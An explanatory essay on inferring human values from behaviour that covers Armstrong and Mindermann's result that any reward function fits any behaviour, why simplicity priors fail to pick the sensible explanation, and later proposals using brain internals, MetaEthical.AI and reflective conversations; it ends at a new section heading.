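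In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can find out if it has to infer a person's planner as well as their reward function. The planner p maps a reward function R to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't teach it anything. The learner only has to split the person's policy π into a planner and a reward function. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

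### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns the reward function into π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. They also prove that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and the only planners it rules out are those that could never produce it.

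Suppose Ana eats bacon on every rushed morning and porridge on every calm one, and has no other food. A friend might say she prefers porridge but gives in to bacon when she is in a hurry. The table compares this explanation with four others that fit her behaviour equally well. Each pair of numbers gives the rewards for bacon and porridge, in that order.

| Explanation | Planner | Rewards when rushed | Rewards when calm | What a helper would serve |
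|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when rushed | Bacon when rushed, whatever the rewards; the better option when calm | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | Porridge every day |
| Indifferent | Bacon when rushed and porridge when calm, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | The option with the higher reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | What she already eats |
| Anti-greedy | The option with the lower reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The opposite of what she eats |
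| Friend's explanation reversed | Bacon when rushed, whatever the rewards; the worse option when calm | 0, −0.5 | 0, −0.5 | Bacon every day |

For any policy π, a learner can construct the three pairs of planner and reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate: the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward, so it can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy pair negates both the greedy planner and its reward function.

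Watching Ana in more environments won't help us choose among the five explanations. Each planner already specifies what she would do in every kitchen and café, and all five explanations predict the same behaviour. Amin and Singh could learn about their agent by moving the walls of its maze because they assumed that it always chose optimally.

Knowing a person's complete program may not reveal their values either. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until somebody presses a switch, then press a second button until somebody presses the switch again, and so on. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides that preference. It may instead want to press the second, and the switch frees it to do so. Or it may always do what it wants, and the switch changes which button gives it pleasure.

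In Bayesian terms, the learner is missing a prior over planners. To update on behaviour, it needs

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

and it can't compute this without P(p). Making all planners equally probable doesn't help. With two mornings and two foods, Ana has four possible policies. If the learner has a finite list of reward functions and considers every possible planner, then for any given reward function exactly a quarter of the planners return the policy she follows. The likelihood is 1/4 for every reward function, so the posterior equals the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

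### How badly a helper can do

A helper that can't exclude any reward function can't guarantee good results. Its regret is the reward that the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward that its own policy earned. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong. For any policy π that the helper follows,

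max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

Under some reward function, the helper's regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose that under a reward function R, the helper's policy earns x, the best policy earns M, and the worst earns m. Under −R, the helper's policy earns −x, and the policy that was worst under R is now the best and earns −m. The helper's regret is therefore M − x under R and x − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the reward function with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound.

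If Ana's rationality is unknown, a helper that has studied her behaviour for years can do no better in the worst case than one that tosses a coin. Suppose a helper chooses between two dishes for her breakfast on one rushed and one calm morning, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Any fixed menu could give her a dish worth −1 both times when the other was worth 1, for a total regret of 4. Tossing a coin each morning limits the expected regret to 2.

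Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a house robot that observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. The signal may be faulty there. But if the robot bakes cakes instead, the signal for cakes may be the faulty one, and standing in the shower may really be good. They don't find this surprising, because if any kind of corruption is possible, the signal has no connection with the true reward. Likewise, if any planner is possible, behaviour has no connection with the true reward. Nobody believes that all planners are equally plausible, so the bound mainly shows that the learner has to make some assumption about them.

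### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible pair

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that assuming simplicity does not solve this problem. That assumption is the usual way around results of this kind, and it counted against the idea that the shopper wanted exactly ten apples and two oranges. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program.

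Their argument uses six basic operations:

1. Run a pair to get its policy, p(R).
2. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it.
3. Turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 otherwise.
4. Add a reward of zero to a planner to make a pair.
5. Add the greedy planner to a reward function to make a pair.
6. Put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.

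Operations 1, 2 and 4 convert any compatible pair into the indifferent pair. Operations 1, 3 and 5 convert any compatible pair into the greedy pair, and adding operation 6 gives the anti-greedy pair. Operation 6 by itself reverses a pair, as in the last row of the table.

A programming language is "c-reasonable" if none of these four conversions adds more than c bits to the length of a pair's shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the question of how small c should be to intuition, but each conversion is easy to program. For example, finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop.

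Suppose the simplest pair that fits Ana's behaviour has a shortest description of 10,000 bits, and c is 100. Converting that pair gives each degenerate pair a description of at most 10,100 bits. No pair that fits her behaviour can have a description shorter than 10,000 bits, so all three are close to the minimum. By the same reasoning, the friend's explanation and its reverse differ in length by at most 100 bits.

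These results are proved for any c-reasonable language, but "close" means close in length. Each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, so a pair that is 100 bits longer is about 10^30 times less probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the prior could still favour it overwhelmingly over the degenerate ones. A learner with this prior will settle on a degenerate pair only if the sensible pair is longer.

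The reversed pair's prior probability depends on the language used to describe it. If each of the two minus signs adds 5 bits to the description, the reversed explanation gets about a thousandth of the original's prior probability. This is because the language has a shorter expression for choosing the highest number than for choosing the lowest. In a language where choosing the lowest has the shorter expression, the prior would favour the reversed explanation by the same factor, even though neither language contains any information about Ana.

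This problem arguably arises wherever Occam's razor is used. A physicist could also put two cancelling minus signs into a theory, but the two versions would usually make the same predictions, so it rarely matters which one is chosen. The choice matters here because the helper discards the planner and acts on the reward function alone, so only one of the minus signs remains.

### The part that remains a conjecture

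Armstrong and Mindermann informally conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments for this but no proof, because they can't formally define a sensible (in their word, "reasonable") pair. They mean one that agrees with people's judgements about what is rational, and a formal definition of that would probably already solve the problem.

A sensible pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. To explain this behaviour sensibly, a pair has to specify how strong the effect is, why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies between people. In each degenerate pair, the size of the mistake is the same everywhere, at zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs and one unit per step for the anti-greedy pair.

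Another argument is that people's judgements about rationality vary, so choosing any particular pair of values and rationality model requires information that isn't in the policy. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Within one culture, people disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, without success.

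These are good reasons to think that the sensible pair has a long description, but they don't show that the description is longer than it needs to be to reproduce the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated, so even its shortest description must be long. Suppose Ana's brain contains something like a preference for porridge and a weakness under time pressure. The shortest program that reproduces everything she does might then work by representing both. In that case every degenerate pair would need a copy of that program plus a few extra bits, and simplicity would favour the sensible pair.

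The best reply builds on the argument about mistakes. A sensible pair has to determine which of Ana's actions are mistakes as well as what she does, so describing it takes more bits than describing her policy alone, unless some short rule derives her mistakes from her behaviour. People have long searched for such a rule without finding one, which is some evidence that none exists, but not strong evidence, because short rules can be very hard to find. The shortest program for a human being may also have dozens of interacting parts, none of them recognisably a reward function, in which case someone would still have to decide which parts to count as values.

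The conference that accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* in 2018 published three reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer similarly objected that the draft simply assumed that the sensible pair was complex. The reviewer added that if the constant in the theorems is large, being "among the simplest" means little, because the number of pairs within that distance of the minimum grows exponentially with the constant. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found the assumption convincing enough to raise the score, but still thought the regret bound added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved. Another reviewer complained that the draft made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

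### Other measures of simplicity

The greedy pair looks inefficient. Its planner finds the best action by checking the reward of every action, and each check runs Ana's entire policy to see whether she would take that action. With three breakfasts on offer, the planner runs the policy three times. A measure that counted running time as well as length might penalise this pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither penalises the indifferent pair, whose planner ignores the rewards and runs the policy once. To keep the greedy pair from being penalised, they let its planner read the program that computes the rewards. The planner detects that this program is only a wrapper around Ana's policy, extracts the policy and runs it once. They only sketch the proof,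 and this step, which the indifferent pair doesn't need, works only for planners that can read programs.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but a learner could combine them. For Ana, it could use the indifferent planner on rushed mornings and the greedy one on calm mornings, with a reward of 1 for porridge when she is calm and zero for everything else. The friend's explanation has the same planner but gives porridge a higher reward than bacon on all mornings, whereas the combined pair gives both dishes zero on rushed mornings. A helper would need to know which reward function is right to decide whether to keep bacon away from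 her.

Machine-learning systems usually penalise complicated models through regularisation rather than by computing Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do in general. Rohin Shah's introduction to Armstrong's post notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, though Shah takes it as a sign that regularisation would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that, for any finite set of pairs, one can invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But designing a language to favour the sensible pair requires knowing which pair that is.

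### Endorsements fit any behaviour too

The pairs discussed so far don't include endorsement, but the one-line proof extends to it. Let the planner take two inputs, a reward function R and an endorsement structure E. Choose any planner p that gives Ana's policy when its input is R, and define a new one by

p*(R, E) = p(R) for every E

This planner does not use endorsements, so Ana's behaviour is compatible with any of them. She may disown her taste for bacon, be proud of it, or, like Frankfurt's wanton addict, have no attitude to it.

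Ana's policy covers everything she would ever say and everything she would do in secret, including saying "I wish I didn't" and paying to stop the bacon deliveries. Under p*, these are just things she does, with no connection to what she approves of. In the earlier example, the learner could reach a probability of 0.88 that Ana disowned her appetite only because the example assumed that people who disown an appetite are eight times as likely to make a secret payment as people who endorse it. Endorsements that never affect a choice are undetectable. To infer the rest, the learner has to assume that they affect choices, and in which direction.

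Excluding planners that ignore endorsements isn't enough. Let q be a sensible planner, under which people resist the desires they disown. Then define

p**(R, E) = q(R, −E)

where −E turns every approval into a disapproval and the reverse. Under p**, people resist the desires they approve of. If q explains Ana's behaviour by saying that she disowns her taste for bacon, p** explains it equally well by saying that she endorses it, at the cost of one more minus sign.

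A simplicity prior may even make matters worse. The indifferent planner can reproduce Ana's behaviour without endorsements, so leaving them out makes the explanation shorter. The shortest explanations are therefore likely to describe everyone as a wanton. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong cites the original result as the reason for looking for the components of preferences in the brain, before combining them in a way that respects meta-preferences. For the same reason, the learner needs a definition of meta-preferences that goes beyond behaviour.

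### Excluding the absurd explanations

Nobody would seriously propose that Ana is anti-greedy. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a reader describes using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Anyone can see that he preferred the sandwich, and that one judgement rules out the anti-greedy explanation and a large share of the other harmful ones. The reader concludes that the need for assumptions is interesting but a weak argument against inferring values, because there are plenty of natural ones.

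Armstrong replies that excluding any particular explanation is easy, but many others will be simpler than the right one. He argues that by the time the designers have excluded them all, they will have specified the right one by hand. The reader is not convinced that a few simple constraints would be insufficient, and Armstrong asks to see them written out.

How much this matters depends on how many bits longer the sensible pair is than its simplest rivals, which Armstrong and Mindermann don't estimate. If the difference is 1,000 bits and each judgement like the one about the knife halves the probability remaining on the rivals, about 1,000 judgements would bring the odds to even. A research team could collect that many in a week. If the difference is 100 million bits, the same approach is hopeless. Either way, the judgements have to be correct and cover cases people disagree about as well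 as clear ones like the knife.

General constraints on the planner might rule out more of the wrong pairs of planner and reward function. Another reader of the post suggests requiring that the person's behaviour serve their reward function much better than random behaviour would, and that the planner run quickly. The first requirement excludes the anti-greedy pair. But a further reply raises the possibility that people's actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understands. A learner that assumed people are good at getting what they want might then infer that they want the terrible future.

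A proposal in *reward learning summary* turns the same idea into a prior. It gives a planner a higher prior probability the more reward that planner would earn on average across randomly chosen reward functions. The reasoning is that evolution makes creatures that are good at pursuing goals more likely to exist.

Ana's two mornings show what this would do. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. On each morning the better of two options is worth 0.75 on average, the worse is worth 0.25, and an option chosen without regard to rewards is worth 0.5. The planners then score as follows:

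| Planner | Average reward per morning |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.75 |
| Gives in when rushed | 0.625 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 |
| Friend's explanation reversed | 0.375 |
| Anti-greedy | 0.25 |

The prior favours the friend's explanation over its reverse, which simplicity couldn't reliably do. But it favours the greedy planner most of all, and so favours the conclusion that bacon is the right breakfast for Ana whenever she eats it. In a short talk, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as a typical example of the simplest explanations of behaviour. So combining this prior with simplicity would not obviously lead the learner away from that explanation.

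### How people read each other's values

People regularly infer each other's values, and they are often right. A friend who watches Ana for a week might say that Ana would rather eat porridge, and Ana might agree. It would be odd if a theorem showed that this kind of inference was impossible.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the friend isn't relying on behaviour alone. People share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they didn't learn these assumptions from observation. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong suggests that evolution gave people similar "empathy modules" for estimating preferences. The friend's module and a stranger's give about the same answer when applied to Ana's behaviour, and so does Ana's own module when applied to her private thoughts. People also use these estimates to predict each other's behaviour, and Armstrong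 suggests that the predictions are good because the two abilities evolved together.

If this is right, the theorem and everyday experience are compatible, and a learner could in principle copy the shared assumptions. But Armstrong expects these assumptions to work well only in typical situations, and they differ somewhat between people and cultures. The theorem therefore matters less for one person trying to understand another than for a powerful AI system that might change human life beyond anything the modules evolved to deal with.

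A commenter on *Is my result wrong* thinks the mathematics leaves out what values are. The commenter compares values to the files on a computer, which are a useful approximate way to describe what the machine does, although someone simulating every transistor wouldn't need them. The commenter says one could "prove" that computers don't have files by changing a few words in the proof that behaviour doesn't determine values.

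This is a fair objection to the conclusion that people have no values, but it is less helpful to a learner that has to find them. Two people who disagree about what is on a disk can consult the specification its file system was designed to, but nobody has a specification for Ana. Treating values as a useful approximate description also doesn't settle whether her rushed bacon reflects her values or a mistake, since both explanations predict it.

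Programmers often supply the missing assumptions without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a team that trains a program to detect clickbait by collecting examples and adjusting the program until its classifications look right. An article counts as clickbait only if people are likely to click on it but wouldn't really want to read it, and the team uses its own sense of what people want to decide which articles qualify. Armstrong thinks this is fine as long as the team knows it is relying on its own judgment and checks whether other people would judge the examples differently. He expects such a program to work poorly on material unlike anything the team considered.

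### Errors that no observation corrects

If a learner divides Ana's behaviour wrongly into values and mistakes, it may never detect the error, because the wrong division predicts the same breakfasts as the right one. This argument, which researchers have made in online discussions of value learning, implies that the designers might have to get a complete theory of human irrationality right at the first attempt. Predicting behaviour is more forgiving, because a learner can start with a rather poor model and improve the model as it checks its predictions against each morning's breakfast.

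If a helper decided that Ana was anti-greedy and served her porridge on rushed mornings and bacon on calm ones, she would presumably object. But her policy includes her objections, and the anti-greedy pair is compatible with the whole policy. The helper would have predicted the complaint and would treat it as another case of Ana acting against her own interests.

An optimist might answer by imagining intelligent aliens whose values and biases are nothing like ours. If the aliens cooperated, and thousands of capable people studied them for generations, it is hard to believe that we would learn nothing about what they wanted. A machine could presumably follow the same procedure as those people. People also notice their own biases, and when they do, they usually think they did something stupid, not that they have no idea what they want.

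This makes it plausible that the problem has a solution, but the researchers in the thought experiment would still need to assume that an alien who says "that was stupid of me" is sincere and knows what it wants. If they were wrong about that, more years of study would let them describe the aliens' behaviour in more detail but wouldn't correct the error. Designers can at least check a proposed account of human values on simple cases, such as whether it ranks a healthy Ana above a sick one. That check would immediately show that the anti-greedy explanation is wrong, but it probably wouldn't catch a subtler error about her rushed mornings.

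## Evidence and assumptions that go beyond behaviour

If a learner can't choose between two explanations of everything Ana does, it needs evidence other than her behaviour, and a reason to think that this evidence shows what she values. That reason will be a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake, and observation alone can't supply it. In an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how the inner workings of a person's mind might provide such evidence.

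### Alice's poker hand

Alice is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob. The five shared cards on the table are 7♥, 10♣, 10♠, Q♣ and K♦. Alice holds K♣ and K♥, which gives her a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. She can't see 45 of the cards, so Bob could have any of 990 pairs, and only that one beats her. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call, in which case the player with the better hand wins the money.

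She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and is relying on the odds. Or perhaps she wants Bob, thinks his confidence means he has the tens, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win big. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice:

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
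| Calls if the chance is | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

Both programs call, but anyone who could read Alice's program would know what she wanted.

Armstrong grants in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that we could normally tell whether Alice wants money or Bob by watching her in other situations, for instance after she had glimpsed Bob's cards. But we would be assuming that Alice resembles other people, because a being could want Bob and still act like a money-lover in every situation, though it wouldn't be much like a human. The theorem about planners and reward functions covers only what a person does, so it doesn't apply to a learner that can also observe what happens inside the person.

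### What an internal symbol refers to

Alice's programs are easy to interpret because their variables have helpful names, but nothing in a brain is labelled "chance of winning". Working out what an internal symbol refers to is called the symbol grounding problem.

Suppose the number that Alice computes from Bob's behaviour is low when he looks confident. If the number is her estimate of her chance of winning, she calls because she expects to lose. But if she thinks Bob is a bluffer, the number could be her estimate of her chance of losing, and she calls because she expects to win. Armstrong raises this ambiguity in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* and suggests looking at how the number changes. If Bob looks confident and then reveals strong cards, an estimate of Alice's chance of winning should be lower the next time he looks confident. It should also be higher when her own cards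 are better.

Armstrong's other example, the word game Codenames, shows how learning can go wrong. Bob gives a clue and Alice has to guess which word he means. Bob says "aquatic" to indicate "dolphin". Using her model of his word associations, Alice picks "New York", which is on the coast, and each correction makes her model worse. This evidence alone is also consistent with her trying to lose. But if the faulty model is part of a larger one that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, it is more natural to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

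In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) treats grounding as a practical problem that algorithms can solve, at least in part, by experiment. A symbol in someone's head refers to bacon if it reliably correlates with bacon across many situations. A learner that searches too freely for such a symbol can find a false match. If it checks a million arbitrary patterns of brain activity against 20 situations, half of them with bacon, about one pattern will match all 20 by chance, because 2^20 is about a million.

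Working out what a pattern refers to is ordinary science, because a wrong guess will lead to wrong predictions. But experiments that test such predictions cannot show that a pattern which ranks porridge above bacon should count as Ana's preference.

### Preferences in mental models

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda, which also contains the layered rule for combining meta-preferences, settles that question by definition. People often imagine two versions of a situation that differ in only one respect and judge one better, as when someone wishes they were rich rather than poor. The agenda calls these judgements partial preferences, and each has a weight. The normative assumption is that a person's preferences consist of these judgements. Armstrong acknowledges that this assumption is a choice and that no fact about the world requires it.

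The definition also covers endorsement, because a meta-preference is the same kind of judgement applied to a model of oneself. If Ana imagines herself without her taste for bacon and thinks that would be better, she rejects the taste, regardless of what she eats. People can also have mixed attitudes to their own reactions. Someone on a roller coaster may want the ride to feel slightly unsafe but not want to be crippled with fear.

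The agenda also addresses values that rest on false beliefs, like those of the smoker who thought smoking was nearly harmless. Suppose a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. The learner counts happiness and respect as his preferences, and steers him away from the relationship if it would bring him neither.

At any moment a person has only a few mental models in mind, so the learner has to ask about the rest or predict the answers. But a question can create a preference that didn't exist before. Armstrong therefore relies on "one-step hypotheticals", questions that call up a single mental model and don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. "Would you rather have porridge tomorrow?" probably qualifies, but an hour's conversation about slaughterhouses doesn't, because the conversation may have created the view Ana holds at the end. Questions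 about extreme situations, such as what people should do if plants were conscious, also count, but Armstrong gives the answers less weight because familiar concepts may not apply.

Even short questions can influence the answers to others. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Ten questions can be asked in more than 3.6 million orders. To avoid choosing an order, the learner would have to predict how Ana would answer each question if nobody had asked her any of the others, which would already require a good model of Ana.

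*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* describes ways to learn about mental models: reading them directly, looking for regret and surprise, and trusting what people say in certain circumstances. Only direct reading goes beyond behaviour. To use the others, the learner has to know which behaviour shows regret and when people tell the truth. Armstrong's example is that a sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer is more likely to be truthful than a worker with an insecure job on stage in front of the whole office. Few people would disagree, but a learner with no initial assumptions about human beings couldn't know this.

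### Whose judgement is it?

A critic in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that looking inside the brain leaves a similar ambiguity. When Ana thinks about her mother, her brain contains a rough model of her mother that includes judgements of good and bad. A learner that finds strong approval of bacon in Ana's brain has to work out whether the approval is Ana's own or part of that model. It also has to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they don't, but he considers people's attitudes to their reflexes genuine meta-preferences. The critic expects most neuroscientists to say they couldn't identify such mental models within ten years, but is more optimistic about this approach than about any other.

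A complete wiring diagram of Ana's brain might not be enough either. Suppose it shows two modules that both receive information from her senses and both feed into a third, which chooses her actions. The diagram fits equally well whether we call the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences" or the other way round. The learner could require preferences to change more slowly than beliefs, which would rule out some ways of labelling the modules. A few such requirements might be enough if beliefs, preferences and biases are fairly separate in the brain, but even a long list might fail if they are thoroughly mixed.

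*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* suggests that extracting partial preferences may require a reliable way of interpreting people as having beliefs and aims. A system trained only to predict people would tend to describe them at a level too fine for values to appear, perhaps as cells and chemicals. A reader replied that human brains also differ in how they represent concepts, yet people learn the values of foreigners reasonably well when they make an honest effort. This is a good reason to think the task is possible, but human brains share a common design, and a learner built differently would need a substitute for that similarity.

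### MetaEthical.AI

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, part of June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project, introduces a computer program that specifies how to work out, from a person's brain, what that person ought to value by their own standards. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it.

The program first looks for the decision algorithm that the brain implements, described in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices. This description must match the brain's causal processes. Translating a brain state into beliefs and preferences and then working out the decision must give the same result as letting the brain run and translating what happens. Many descriptions could pass this test, so Ku adds further criteria, which *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists. The best algorithm compresses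 the brain's workings into a short description, explains as much of them as possible, has coherent probabilities, and is instrumentally rational, meaning it chooses suitable means to its ends.

Next, the program works out what the beliefs and preferences are about. The simplest symbols refer to the person's own sensations. More complicated ones refer to logical and causal combinations of these, such as "whatever causes this sensation".

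The algorithm includes higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. To find out what values these preferences lead to, Ku's program simulates every way the person could continue from their present state and combines the resulting utility functions. It gives more weight to continuations that are likely, that satisfy the person's higher-order criteria well, and that have not changed the person's values in unrelated ways. Ku calls this last condition "agential identity".

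Suppose Ana has only two possible continuations. In one, she watches a film about pig farming and comes to disown her taste for bacon. In the other, she makes friends who love food and comes to approve of it. With invented scores, and assuming that the program multiplies them, the weights might be:

| Continuation | Likelihood | Meets her own criteria | Agential identity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
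| Film, disowns the taste | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Friends, approves of it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.150 |

Disapproval gets 59% of the total weight. If the film persuaded partly through its music and editing, its agential identity might be only 0.5. Its weight would then be 0.12, and approval would get 56% of the total. The answer therefore depends on what counts as a distortion of Ana's values.

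A commenter on Ku's summary asks how to identify distortions, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste" and much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku replies that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. Ku expects this definition to cover noise, biases and mere associations, but they are examples rather than part of it. Because the criteria are each person's own and not a universal standard, applying the definition needn't make everyone alike. A higher-order criterion that the person ends up rejecting counts as a reason that other reasons have overruled, not as a distortion.

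On this reply, the program must first find Ana's higher-order criteria, which it gets from the decision algorithm it chose at the start. The demand for instrumental rationality in that choice is a normative assumption. An algorithm in which Ana wants bacon on rushed mornings makes her look more rational than one in which she wants porridge and gives in, but the second might match her brain more closely or have a shorter description. Someone has to decide how much weight to give rationality, fit to her brain and brevity. Ku's approach still has an advantage over a simplicity prior on planners and rewards, because the description has to fit what happens inside Ana's brain as well as what she does.

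Nobody can run MetaEthical.AI on a human brain. Ku says that its only uncomputable part is Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace. The rest is computable in principle but would take absurdly long. When Ku described the procedures, about 42% of them, mostly the simpler ones, had automated tests. MetaEthical.AI is therefore best understood as a precise definition that a practical learner might try to approximate.

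### Feelings as evidence about one's own values

Ku's program estimates what Ana would conclude about her own values. People seem to draw such conclusions themselves when they say things like "I thought I wanted that job, but it bored me". Some researchers take these remarks literally. They think that people have beliefs about their own values, that these beliefs can be wrong, and that people correct them using the pleasant or unpleasant feelings things produce as evidence.

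For example, a person tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Hearing that they are healthy raises the person's opinion again without any new feeling, because the person already values health. Finally, the person reflects that insects in the mouth would disgust them in any case, so the disgust shows little about their values, and they partly reverse the drop in opinion it caused.

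Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person starts with a 30% probability that escamoles conflict with their values. If they have a 90% chance of feeling disgusted when a food conflicts with their values and a 10% chance when it doesn't, feeling disgusted raises the probability to 79%. But if an automatic aversion to insects makes those chances 95% and 90%, the same feeling raises the probability only to 31%.

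This could give a learner a useful account of endorsement. The person feels both the disgust and the enjoyment, but disowns the disgust because they believe it comes from something other than what they care about. It would also give the learner a reason to pay attention to disappointment. If Ana says after a week of porridge that she thought she would like it more, she may be correcting a mistake about what she values, not just reporting a new preference.

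However, Ana has to assume something about how her values produce her feelings. She might attribute her enjoyment of bacon to an evolved liking for salt and fat, and take her guilt as evidence of what she really values. Or she might attribute the guilt to diet advertisements and take the enjoyment as evidence instead. Both accounts fit the same feelings. The probability of a feeling given her values plays the same part in her reasoning as the choice model does in the learner's, and she can't learn which probabilities are right by looking inward. If the learner adopts her conclusion, it also relies on her assumption.

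It is also unclear what she is supposed to be discovering. Critics of this view accept that people's desires shift as they learn and think, but doubt that the desires converge on anything worth calling "values". A supporter replies that some of a person's beliefs about their values may refer to something real and others to nothing, but admits that nobody yet understands what makes the difference. The proposal makes the normative assumption that the feelings are evidence of something real.

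### Asking people to reflect

Researchers can already prompt people to think harder about what they want before a learner infers their values. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this through conversation. The system shows a person varied examples of an artificial agent's behaviour, and the person comments on them. A language model, GPT-3.5, then suggests which features the person may be relying on and others to consider. If the person's view changes, they can go through the examples again.

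The system then asks about the example whose label is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it assigns to the two possible labels. An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.1. Afterwards, the language model judges new examples with the whole conversation in its context.

In one study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. In another, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. After a reflective conversation, each person labelled 50 cases. Blair and colleagues compared the system's predictions with those of a similar system without the conversation and those of small neural networks trained on up to 30 labels per person.

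| Share of labels predicted correctly | Respect (21 people) | Car accidents (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on that person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect adjust for the unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The conversation's advantage is unlikely to be chance in the respect study (p = 0.002) but is less certain in the smaller study (p = 0.05). The conversational system beat the networks on respect, where people disagreed more. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. Participants agreed more about car accidents, where the networks did better, but the networks needed 30 labels per person, while the conversational system used only six examples.

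The conversation's effect on the participants is less clear. Blair and colleagues believe that people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences rather than simply report them. In interviews after the respect study, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definition of respect. Seven of the 21 went through the examples a second time, as did one of the nine in the other study. Because people labelled the test cases after the conversation, the system may have predicted their labels better partly because it had moved them towards definitions it suggested. The study can't separate this effect from that of helping people express what they already thought.

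A learner might also deliberately influence how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to express their preferences in a way that better fits the learner's choice model. If this changes only how people answer, it makes the choice model more accurate. But a learner that observes only the answers can't check that people's preferences have stayed the same.

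An experiment could test whether reflection reveals endorsements or creates them. Researchers could record people's starting views, then randomly assign them to conversations in which a language model makes different suggestions. One group might hear about pig farming first and the pleasures of food second, and another group the reverse. If both groups ended up with similar attitudes to their taste for bacon, that would be some evidence that the attitudes existed before the conversations. Different attitudes would suggest that the conversations had created at least some of them. Similar attitudes wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might have influenced both groups in the same way.

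If Ana's view did depend on the conversation, the learner would have to decide which version of her to believe. *Constructive Alignment* assesses a course of events by the preferences the person has at the end, and allows only limited dissatisfaction. This catches choices that people come to regret. But if one conversation would leave Ana ashamed of her taste for bacon and another would leave her at peace with it, she might approve of the result in both cases.

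## When the learner's actions change the person

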